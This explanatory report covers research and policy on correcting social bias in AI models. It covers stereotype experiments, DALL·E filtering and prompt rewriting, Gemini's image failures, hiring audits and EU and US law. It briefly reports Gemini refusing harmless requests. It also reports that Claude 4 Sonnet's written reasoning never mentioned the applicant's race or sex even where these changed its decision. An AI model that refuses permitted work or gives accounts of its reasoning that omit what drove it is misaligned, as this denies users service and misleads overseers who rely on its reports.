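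In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) found that stereotyped advice strengthened people's existing bias, and that advice against the stereotype reversed it but had less influence. In four experiments, 782 participants chose words to describe strangers from photographs of their faces, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. The advice against the stereotype worked better when GPT-3.5 wrote a description of the person than when participants saw only the recommended words. Some participants may have followed the advice without changing their minds, but an employer who follows biased advice harms the applicant even if the employer's own views stay the same.

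### Why more of the same may change little

These results conflict less than they seem to. Most adults already know that physicists are usually men and nurses usually women, so a few more pictures give them little reason to change their minds. They are easier to influence when they are judging a job they have never heard of or a graduate they know only from a profile.

Stereotyped pictures could still be harmful even though they had no measurable effect in one session. If a lifetime of similar pictures helped to form a stereotype, another twelve sets would add little to it. To measure what the pictures contribute, researchers would have to change what people see for months or years.

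Many of these experiments also exaggerated the inequality. Sim's group showed some people only male physicists, and the share of white men in Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers was nearly twice the real share of men of any race. Such experiments can't test Engelmann and Susser's claim that even an accurate portrayal can sustain a hierarchy. To test it, researchers would have to compare the effects of accurate and balanced proportions for an occupation people know. Kay's group came closest, and their result suggests that a single page of image search results has a small effect.

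### Do the effects last?

Most of the experiments measured their effects in the same session. The two-week gap in Kay's experiment came before people saw the pictures, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Guilbeault's group tested people again three days later on how strongly they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only those who had looked up pictures still showed a stronger association than the control group. The researchers call these results suggestive because scores on this test varied more between their experiments than people's stated opinions did.

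A single exposure has a weak effect, but repeated exposure may strengthen it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also describes a task in which 50 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by about 25 percentage points. Their estimates rose by about one point per round over five rounds, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Judging dots is very different from stereotyping people, and all five rounds took place within one experiment, but the result shows that people can absorb a bias gradually without copying any particular answer.

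Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often were more openly sexist. The pictures might be the cause, but frequent users may differ in other ways.

### Could corrected outputs mislead?

The arguments for and against correction both depend on the fact that people treat pictures as evidence about the world. Participants who saw pages on which 70% of the perukers were women concluded that a peruker was probably a woman, although the researchers had chosen the proportion. An image generator that showed every unfamiliar occupation as half female could mislead people in the same way. But if one page moves an estimate by only two points, the generator would be unlikely to hide the shortage of women surgeons from someone who already knew about it.

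Children know less about most jobs than adults do. They might therefore learn more from balanced pictures about which jobs are open to them, as Munton's work suggests. They might also be more easily misled by those pictures about who does the jobs now. The experiments described here tested adults, so they can't show which effect would be larger in children.

Critics also fear that people who underestimate a gap will support fewer measures to close it. None of these experiments tested that, or whether balanced pictures change what people want to do themselves, although AlDahoul and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing women in science encouraged girls to consider the field. Researchers could test both by showing people either balanced or accurate pictures of surgeons over several weeks, then asking them what share of surgeons are women, whether they would consider the job, and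 whether hospitals should do more to recruit women.

The evidence on trust is indirect. Kay's participants rated search results more highly when the pictures matched the stereotype of the occupation, but they didn't know that anyone had altered the mix. Labels have had inconsistent effects. AlDahoul's group found no evidence that labelling faces as AI-generated made a difference. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them. When they thought the AI was another person, they changed it 17% of the time. These experiments don't show whether telling people that a developer adjusted who appears in a picture would lower trust, because that is different from telling them that the picture came from an AI.

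### When outputs become training data

People publish generated text and pictures online, where developers collect material to train the next model. A letter in *Drowning in a Mechanical Chorus* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) predicts that machine-generated text will soon far exceed human writing, so future models will learn mainly from the output of earlier ones. A bias in one model could then grow in the next.

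Whether a gender imbalance grows from one model to the next depends on whether each model amplifies the imbalance in its training data. AlDahoul and colleagues found equal numbers of men and women in a sample of pictures from the LAION collection, but 65% men when they asked a version of Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a person". Suppose that half of the next training set came from this generator and the other half still had equal numbers. Men would then make up 57.5% of the training pictures. If the next model also raised the share of men by 15 percentage points, 72.5% of the people in its pictures would be men. If each model instead reproduced the proportions in its training data, the share would stay at 50%, however much of the data was machine-made.

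A model that exaggerates a bias can pass it on to people as well as to other models. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, a first group of 50 people judged slightly more than half of the sets to be sad, although the sets were balanced. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. The network exaggerated the majority in its data, as did the program that wrote "she" for every nurse in a noisy recording. Another group of people then worked with the network and became more biased. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

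This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it concerns sad faces rather than a social group. For social bias, the experiment with financial managers covers only how a model affects people, because the researchers did not train a new generator on the participants' changed choices. AlDahoul's comparison covers only how training data affects a model. Neither follows a stereotype through several generations of models.

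The loop would spread corrections as well as stereotypes. If people publish enough of the stories in which language models overrepresent women, the next models will learn from those stories. The stories would then be part of the written record, so a later model could include the same share of women and reflect the record accurately.

### Which assumption has more support?

The case for correction has more evidence, especially when a system helps someone write about or judge a particular person. Biased assistance changed which careers students recommended, and the students didn't notice. Correcting such advice loses little accuracy about the world, because people don't use one graduate's career plan to learn who works in engineering.

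There is good evidence that people who see pictures of an unfamiliar job are likely to believe whatever proportions the pictures show. A developer who shows equal numbers of people from each group may therefore weaken a stereotype but also give viewers a false figure. For familiar jobs, there is little evidence that a few pictures make much difference either way, and nobody knows the effect of seeing them for years.

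The objection that corrected outputs mislead people is strongest when they are trying to learn about the workforce, for example when a pupil searches for pictures of surgeons for a school project on women in medicine.

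## What happened when developers corrected their models?

Companies have corrected models that millions of people use, and have described how they did it and what went wrong. One of the earliest accounts is about a filter that OpenAI built for an unrelated purpose.

### A filter that removed women

In 2022, OpenAI was preparing its image generator DALL·E 2. To keep it from producing pornography and gore, the company removed sexual and violent images from the hundreds of millions of captioned images it used for training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company preferred removing too many images to removing too few. The filter discarded about 5% of the images, and most of the discarded ones broke no rule.

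To check the filter's effects, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version. For the prompt "a ceo", the first drew more men than women, while the second drew almost only men. The filter had made the word "woman" 14% rarer in the captions and the word "man" only 6% rarer. OpenAI suspected that pictures on the web show women in more sexualised ways than men, and that its filter might also be biased.

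The two percentages are too small to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives. Suppose women made up 20% of those pictures, and the filter removed 14% of the women and 6% of the men. Women would still make up nearly 19% of the remaining pictures. Either the filter removed a much larger share of women from the pictures relevant to this prompt, or the generator amplified a small change in its data.

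OpenAI corrected the imbalance caused by filtering by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a collection starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, dogs make up only a third of what is left, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. For the real collection, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a picture came from the full version rather than the filtered one. If that probability was 80%, pictures of that kind were four times as common in the full version as in the filtered one, so the picture received a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

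After this reweighting, both words were within 1% of their original frequency, and the generator behaved much more like the copy trained on the full collection. OpenAI aimed to match that collection, not to equalize the numbers of men and women. It left the collection's own biases for later, calling their correction "a difficult sociotechnical task". The filter had made the generator less faithful to the collection and more unequal, so the repair improved both.

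### Rewriting the prompt

About a month later, OpenAI did move DALL·E 2's outputs away from the record. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make pictures "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", describes a person without giving a race or gender. A spokesperson told New Scientist that the company did this by modifying users' prompts, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

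The target was therefore the general population rather than the people who fight fires, but OpenAI's evidence did not show whether the pictures matched that population. Users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, which shows that the pictures had become more varied but not that their proportions matched any population.

Rewriting prompts also leaves the generator's own associations in place. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) regard the method as superficial because the bias can return wherever nobody rewrites the prompt. Leaving the associations in place is partly an advantage for a company that wants to keep the underlying model faithful and control its outputs, as Deery and Bailey recommend.

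For the next version, OpenAI had ChatGPT turn vague requests into detailed ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, as a side effect, early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to nonhuman things. Details could also spread from one person to another. In a prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist, calling the guitarist Asian tended to make the violinist Asian too, but calling him African had no similar effect on her.

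OpenAI scored several setups on how well they rewrote prompts as it intended. With no special instructions the score was 60.8, and the best setup, which used an additional language model, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI released a simpler setup that scored 64.0, a gain about a fifth as large, because it also had to consider speed and user experience. It also replaced its broad filters for sexual and violent images with looser ones and added narrower filters, partly to stop losing pictures of women.

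### Gemini and the German soldier

In February 2024, Google gave its assistant, Gemini, the ability to generate pictures of people, then withdrew the feature three weeks later. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings for users and had seemed unwilling to draw white people at all.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan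 wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image.

A request for "a doctor" leaves race and sex open, because there are doctors of every race and both sexes. A request for "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race or sex either, but the country and year make both nearly certain. The user leaves them out because they seem unnecessary, much as caption writers mention an engineer's sex mainly when she is a woman. A rule that adds variety whenever a prompt doesn't mention race or sex treats the two requests alike, because it ignores what the prompt implies.

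The two pictures would also teach different things. On Munton's account, a picture of a woman surgeon can help a child see that women can do the job. A picture of a Black soldier in Hitler's army suggests that a regime founded on racial hierarchy welcomed everyone, so a correction meant to reduce inequality ends up hiding an injustice that the viewer ought to know about.

Exempting every prompt that contains a date would not solve the problem. "A soldier in 1943" could be Indian, Chinese or African American, or a woman in the Red Army, and a generator that drew only white men would misrepresent the war. "A German soldier" with no date could well be a woman. To apply the correction only where the prompt leaves something open, a developer needs a model with accurate information about the past, such as who served in which army and when. A model that had lost this information would repeat Gemini's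 mistake.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the failure was unacceptable and promised new product guidelines, launch procedures and tests, according to the radio station Michigan Public (2024). Later that year, Google let users generate pictures of people again with a new generator, Imagen 3, at first only in English and for paying users. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better test sets and "clear product principles", and tells users that they control the result, but it does not specify what mix of people the prompt "a doctor" should now produce.

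### Separate tests for open and fixed prompts

OpenAI distinguished between cases like the doctor and the soldier when it tested the image generator built into GPT-4o, its main model at the time. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports one set of tests for open prompts, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and another for prompts whose wording or history fixes the answer, such as "The founding fathers". The open-prompt results below cover only pictures of one person.

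| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompts: men | 86% | 79% |
| Open prompts: white people | 90% | 67% |
| Open prompts that produced both sexes in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Fixed prompts: people shown as expected | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o gave more varied pictures for open prompts and more historically accurate ones for other prompts, so a model can gain variety without losing accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whether the correction caused both improvements, because GPT-4o was also a different and more capable kind of generator.

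The overall share of women doesn't show how much the results varied between prompts. For 54% of the open prompts, all 20 pictures showed people of the same sex. If every prompt had produced men 79% of the time, this would have happened for fewer than one prompt in a hundred (0.79 to the power of 20 is about 0.009). The prompts must therefore have differed widely, with many producing men nearly every time. A developer could raise women's overall share to half by making the model draw more female nurses and teachers, even if it still never drew a female engineer.

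The choice of prompts also affects the overall share. When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 3 with real users in 2023, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. Users may ask for women more often than OpenAI did in its test prompts.

GPT-4o's results for race were poor by the standard OpenAI announced in 2022, which was to reflect the diversity of the world's population. Only 2% of the people in its pictures for open prompts appeared Indian, although India has more than a sixth of the world's population. The share who appeared East Asian was also 2%, down from 7% in DALL·E 3. But OpenAI no longer described its aim in terms of the world's population. It now wanted "a relevant range of possibilities" and said that no single balance was correct.

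OpenAI planned to measure progress by entropy, which here runs from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when all groups are equally common. The company said it expected neither extreme and would work to raise the figure for gender. It gave no threshold for deciding when the result was fair enough. Smith and colleagues found the same gap in much of the research on image generators.

The public can no longer follow this progress for OpenAI's newer generators. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) gives results for sexual, violent, hateful and political images, among others, but none for who appears when the user doesn't specify.

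### Hiring and the overshoot

The target is easier to state for hiring decisions, where two applications that differ only in the applicant's name should be treated the same. Economists have long tested employers by sending them pairs of invented applications like these, and researchers now test language models the same way.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job advertisements. One applicant in each pair had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name, and the model decided whether to invite each one to a telephone interview. The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, made the same decision about both applicants in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it invited only the applicant with the white name 953 times and only the applicant with the Black name 443 times, an advantage for white names of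 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. An earlier field experiment found a gap of 1.6 points among large American employers.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training at first overcorrected models and that better methods are now bringing them back towards equality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap in 2026. But the evidence from before 2024 comes from a single model, and no other company's models show the whole pattern. A model's size may matter as much as its age. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names,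 while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had none.

Gaps can be much larger when the task looks more like real hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias with simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate. When they kept those instructions but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, some models chose Black applicants or women for interviews more often than otherwise identical white applicants or men, by up to 12 percentage points. With the description of Meta, the racial gap was between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

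The gap remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity, which suggests that this language did not cause it. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have alerted an employer.

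Audits can also disagree because they measure different things. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man.

Other differences come from how the auditor signals the applicant's group and from what the auditor compares:

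- *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed the models' answers in different and sometimes opposite ways. It also cites audits in which models gave worse advice about people with names typical of women and minorities, or favoured white over Hispanic applicants.
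- *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared each résumé with a version that had no name. Some models marked down résumés with names, and others marked them up. A gap between two groups therefore doesn't reveal whether the model helped one or penalised the other.
- Two audits of the same version of GPT-3.5 reached opposite conclusions, according to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination over pregnancy and political affiliation.

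Realistic details alone don't produce a large gap either. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues (2025) that included job descriptions and locations and found race and gender gaps of only one or two percent.

If the aim is equal treatment, a model that favours Black names by three points has failed just as GPT-3.5-turbo did. The reversal looks more like a side effect of training than a policy of redressing past exclusion, though someone who wanted such redress might defend it. Such a policy would not disappear when a company releases a larger model or a user asks for reasoning first. It also would not help applicants with Black names while penalising those who write in African American English, as the models in Törnberg's test did.

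One possible explanation is that the training penalised only one kind of mistake. Suppose raters mark an answer down when it seems unfair to a Black applicant but never check for unfairness to a white one. A model can then keep improving its score after the gap between the groups has closed, because raters don't penalise it for favouring Black applicants. The companies haven't published enough to confirm this, and post-training shifted OLMo 3 towards one group for reasons nobody has identified.

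Karvonen and Marks show what happens when the correction has a definite end point. They found directions in the models' internal numbers that correspond to race and to sex. If u is such a direction, with length one, and v is the list of numbers the model has computed, they replaced v with

v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the averages for the two groups. If the average is 4 for white applicants and 2 for Black applicants, every applicant ends up at 3. The older method for word embeddings would have set the value to 0, and in early trials this left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

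With the midpoint method, the gaps were usually under one percentage point and always under 2.5, even with the realistic prompts. The method also worked when the applicant's college was the only hint of their race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models. An employer who rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't make this change, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers.

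### What the companies now say they want

Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* sets different standards for different tasks, much as Deery and Bailey recommend. When a user asks for a summary of a document, Gemini should not add information or value judgements. It should answer factual questions accurately and respond to creative requests with imagination. On divisive topics, it should present several points of view unless the user asks for a particular one.

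Google's documents are less definite about stereotypes. *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rules out statements that dehumanise protected groups or advocate discrimination against them, but has no separate rule about stereotypes. *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, mentions minimising "inaccurate overgeneralizations and biases", and lists responses that reflect only one demographic as a problem. A generator that drew only male surgeons would clearly fall short of this standard. If 18% of the surgeons it drew were women, as in the American workforce, the pattern would be accurate and both sexes would appear. It is unclear from Google's wording whether the company would want to change that pattern.

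Google also corrects for political bias. It warns that a model trained on public web text may absorb only one side of a controversial issue, and says it uses feedback to train Gemini not to endorse a side. If 80% of what people had written about a tax supported it, a model that reflected that writing would usually support the tax too, but Google wants Gemini to present both views. Google does not ask for balance where the facts are clear. If a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain that it was real and then mention some of the popular arguments.

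Developers could use the same methods to move a model towards any political view. A company that thought the web leaned too far to the left could use filtering, reweighting and rewards to make its model more conservative, and a company with the opposite view could do the reverse. Both could call their models balanced, and users could not check the claim unless the company said what balance it was aiming for.

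OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the user. According to its 2025 addendum, the generator should follow a user who specifies someone's race or sex, even if that makes the picture historically inaccurate. A film-maker, for example, can ask for a Black actor as a German officer and get one. When users don't specify, OpenAI hopes eventually to adapt the pictures to where they live. That might make the pictures more familiar, but in a country with hardly any women surgeons, it could also bring back the pattern OpenAI set out to change in 2022.

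## Do laws ask for accuracy, for equality or for both?

Equality laws mostly govern decisions about real people, such as who gets a job or a loan, so OpenAI and Google could largely decide for themselves who appears in the pictures their models generate. For decisions about real people, the European Union wants both accuracy and equality. In the United States, the federal government has argued since 2025 that the two can conflict, and that a company that corrects its model without saying so may be deceiving its customers.

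### Copying the data and passing the test

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex or race. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is a suitable and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. In 1986, for example, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of Bilka, a German department store that excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme. The court ruled that if far more women than men worked part-time, Bilka had to show that the exclusion met a real business need.

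The ban on direct discrimination mostly expresses formal equality. The ban on indirect discrimination comes closer to substantive equality, which in EU law also aims to change the circumstances that keep groups unequal. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that substantive equality is the aim of EU non-discrimination law, and that many of the fairness measures computer scientists use don't serve that aim.

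Wachter and colleagues sort these measures by whether a program that copied its data perfectly would pass. If a program reproduced the earlier employer's records, with 50 qualified men and 30 qualified women among 100 applicants of each sex, its error rates would be equal but it would fail demographic parity. They call measures such as equal error rates "bias preserving", because a program can pass them while reproducing the gap in the data. They call demographic parity "bias transforming", because a program can pass it only by departing from its data, unless the groups' base rates are already equal.

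An employer that relies on a bias-preserving measure may therefore produce unequal outcomes that count as evidence of indirect discrimination, and would then have to justify them. For decisions about individuals, Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures, which require someone to decide openly which gaps are acceptable.

The measure they favour is conditional demographic disparity, which they had proposed in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). It compares a group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people rejected, among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose a company fills jobs in two departments:

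| | Women hired | Women rejected | Men hired | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Customer support | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 44 | 56 |

Women are 37% of the people a company hires and 57% of those it rejects. This disparity, which looks like discrimination, disappears when the departments are separated. Women are 20% of both groups in engineering and 80% of both in customer support. The overall figures differ because most women applied to customer support, where the company rejected most applicants. A court would still have to decide whether separating the departments is fair. If the company had steered women towards customer support, the overall figures would be the better evidence.

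### Objections to this reading of EU law

EU law allows some unequal outcomes, as the defence available to Bilka shows. A program that preserves a gap in its data may be lawful if the employer can justify the gap. Wachter and colleagues accept this. Their argument is about who has to justify what, and it doesn't establish that EU law requires equal outcomes.

EU law limits how far an employer may go to produce equal results. In 1995, the Court of Justice ruled against a law in Bremen that automatically promoted a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were underrepresented. Two years later it accepted a similar German rule that allowed exceptions in the man's favour. A program that gives every woman extra points until the totals match looks more like the first rule than the second, and could expose the employer to claims from the men it rejects.

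No fairness measure can settle a legal case. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023) compared fairness measures with the Court's reasoning and concluded that the law is not a decision tree. They also found that both computer scientists and judges often leave their moral assumptions unstated. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2020 that automating fairness may be impossible in Europe because the law leaves so much to the circumstances of each case. Their preference for one class of measures is therefore a presumption at most.

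The labels can also mislead. Equal opportunity counts as bias preserving because a model that reproduces the data perfectly satisfies it, yet in Blum and Stangl's setting equal opportunity undid the distortion in the records and demographic parity did not. What a measure preserves depends on whether and how the records are wrong.

These laws do not settle who should appear in a story about a surgeon. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services does not apply to the content of media and advertising. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers a picture from an image generator, but someone who asks for a picture of a surgeon and gets a man has not obviously been denied any good or service.

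### Bias and accuracy in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains of discrimination. The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce any such biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under a separate article, the system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and if it keeps learning after release, its developer must guard against biased outputs becoming later inputs.

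High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide whom educational institutions admit. General-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT don't fall under these data rules merely because someone could use them for such tasks. Their developers have lighter duties, which include documenting their methods for detecting identifiable biases.

The requirement that data be representative addresses representation bias but does little about historical bias, because a complete and error-free file of a company's past hiring decisions can accurately record discrimination. Mittelstadt raised this problem while the Act was still a proposal. In a talk described by HeiCAD, an AI centre at the university in Düsseldorf, he distinguished technical bias, which comes from how engineers build a system, from societal bias, which comes from institutions and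 culture. The final text covers both to the extent that they lead to prohibited discrimination. It therefore relies on equality law, but does not resolve the dispute over what that law requires.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a rejected applicant in Europe has to rely mainly on older equality and data protection laws.

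### Truth as a condition of sale

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that sets two conditions for the language models US federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

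The order cites an image generator, clearly Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A rule about historical accuracy would cover that failure. The rule is harder to apply when a user asks for a picture of "a surgeon", which isn't a request for facts or analysis. The order doesn't specify whether a neutral model would draw women 18% of the time, half the time, or as often as they appear in its training pictures. Brookings, a think tank, asked what freedom from the dogmas the order names would mean in practice. The order also names the dogmas of only one side, which is odd for a definition of neutrality.

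Still, a government may reasonably want to know what it is buying. In December 2025, the White House's budget office followed up with guidance that relies mostly on disclosure. It tells agencies to obtain documents such as descriptions of the model and its permitted uses, and to give users a way to report outputs that break the principles.

The July order applied only to the government's own purchases. It describes the government as "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). But a second order in December 2025, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), targeted state laws on AI. It warned that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for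 protected groups. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order also set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and restricted some federal funding for states that keep them.

### Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. It defined such discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". The December order quoted this phrase but left out "unlawful", which matters because American law has never treated every difference in outcomes as unlawful. However, the law exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants to redress historical discrimination, which gives some support to the complaint that it favoured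 one view of equality.

Colorado's AI Act never took full effect. In April 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed it on 14 May and replaced it with a new act, due to start on 1 January 2027. The new act focuses less on the technology and more on the outcomes it produces, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that in October enforcement was still suspended because of the lawsuit and the state's attorney general was about to hold a hearing on detailed rules. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a law forces models to produce false results.

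The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took up that argument on 1 July 2026 in a proposed policy statement, which its two commissioners voted to publish. The December order had told the agency to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies when states require changes to "truthful outputs" (FTC, 2026). The law firm ZwillGen calls the order's approach a notable reversal because earlier FTC guidance had treated algorithmic bias itself as a legal risk.

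Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the reasoning behind the proposal. Companies market AI as a tool for solving problems, so they implicitly promise the best output they can reasonably achieve. Consumers trust this promise, and one developer found that they accept answers without checking them further over 90% of the time. A company therefore misleads consumers if it secretly steers its model towards another goal, such as correcting "historical injustices" in the facts, even if a state law requires it to. Federal law overrides a state law that requires deception because the two conflict.

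Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the Colorado law at the centre of the dispute had already been repealed. That criticism is only partly right, because the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to the "recently revised" act, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites a section of the new law as the one the FTC meant.

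A policy statement is the least binding tool the FTC has, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026). This one was still a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have followed. But it shows companies what the agency might pursue, and its argument would matter in any court that hears a challenge to a state law.

### Is correction a form of deception?

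Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. Whether a correction is deceptive under this test depends on whether the output asserts a fact, helps decide something about a person, or fills in a detail that the user left open.

The FTC's case is strongest for assertions of fact. If a user asks what share of American surgeons are women and a company has trained its model to answer "half", the company has misled the user about something anyone can check. Hidden steering is also hard to notice, as with the students who didn't realise their writing assistant was pushing them towards stereotypical careers. Critics at three digital rights and communications campaign groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), accept that a single factual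 claim can be accurate or inaccurate but deny that a model's behaviour as a whole can be.

The FTC lacks a real case to support its theory. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found that all but one of its examples were hypothetical, and the exception concerned a company that exaggerated how well its chatbot could replace customer service staff. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency names no deceived consumer. The theory concerns intention more than accuracy. The FTC excuses errors that come from technical limits, so a wrong answer of "half" would be lawful if it were accidental but unlawful if the model had been trained to give it.

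Suppose an employer buys a program to rank applicants and the seller has secretly lowered the scores of all the men. The employer wanted the best applicants and got something else, so the Federal Trade Commission could plausibly call this deception. But a 1991 federal law already bans employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests by race or sex. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones.

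American law also restricts tests that disadvantage one group without a good reason. Under a rule of thumb from 1978, agencies suspect a problem if one group's acceptance rate is below four fifths of another's. The employer who accepts 50% of men and 30% of women has a ratio of 0.6. To reach 0.8 without rejecting more men, it would have to accept 40 women, and if the records are right, ten of them would be unqualified. This illustrates the "false results" argument. But the employer can instead show that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business. This defence will often succeed if the test measures who can do the work, unless a less discriminatory test would serve as well. The law therefore seldom requires a company to make errors, though a cautious one might make them to avoid a lawsuit. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but rejected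 applicants can still sue.

The argument also assumes that the records are right, a position Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". Hospitals' past spending understated the needs of Black patients, so a program that corrected the figures would have told doctors more about who was ill. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) cites early facial recognition systems, which worked well for white men and worse for almost everyone else until developers improved the training data. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, says its members already test for such problems to meet legal and contractual requirements. But these corrections deal with missing people or bad measurements, so they don't answer the FTC's argument where the records accurately describe an unequal world.

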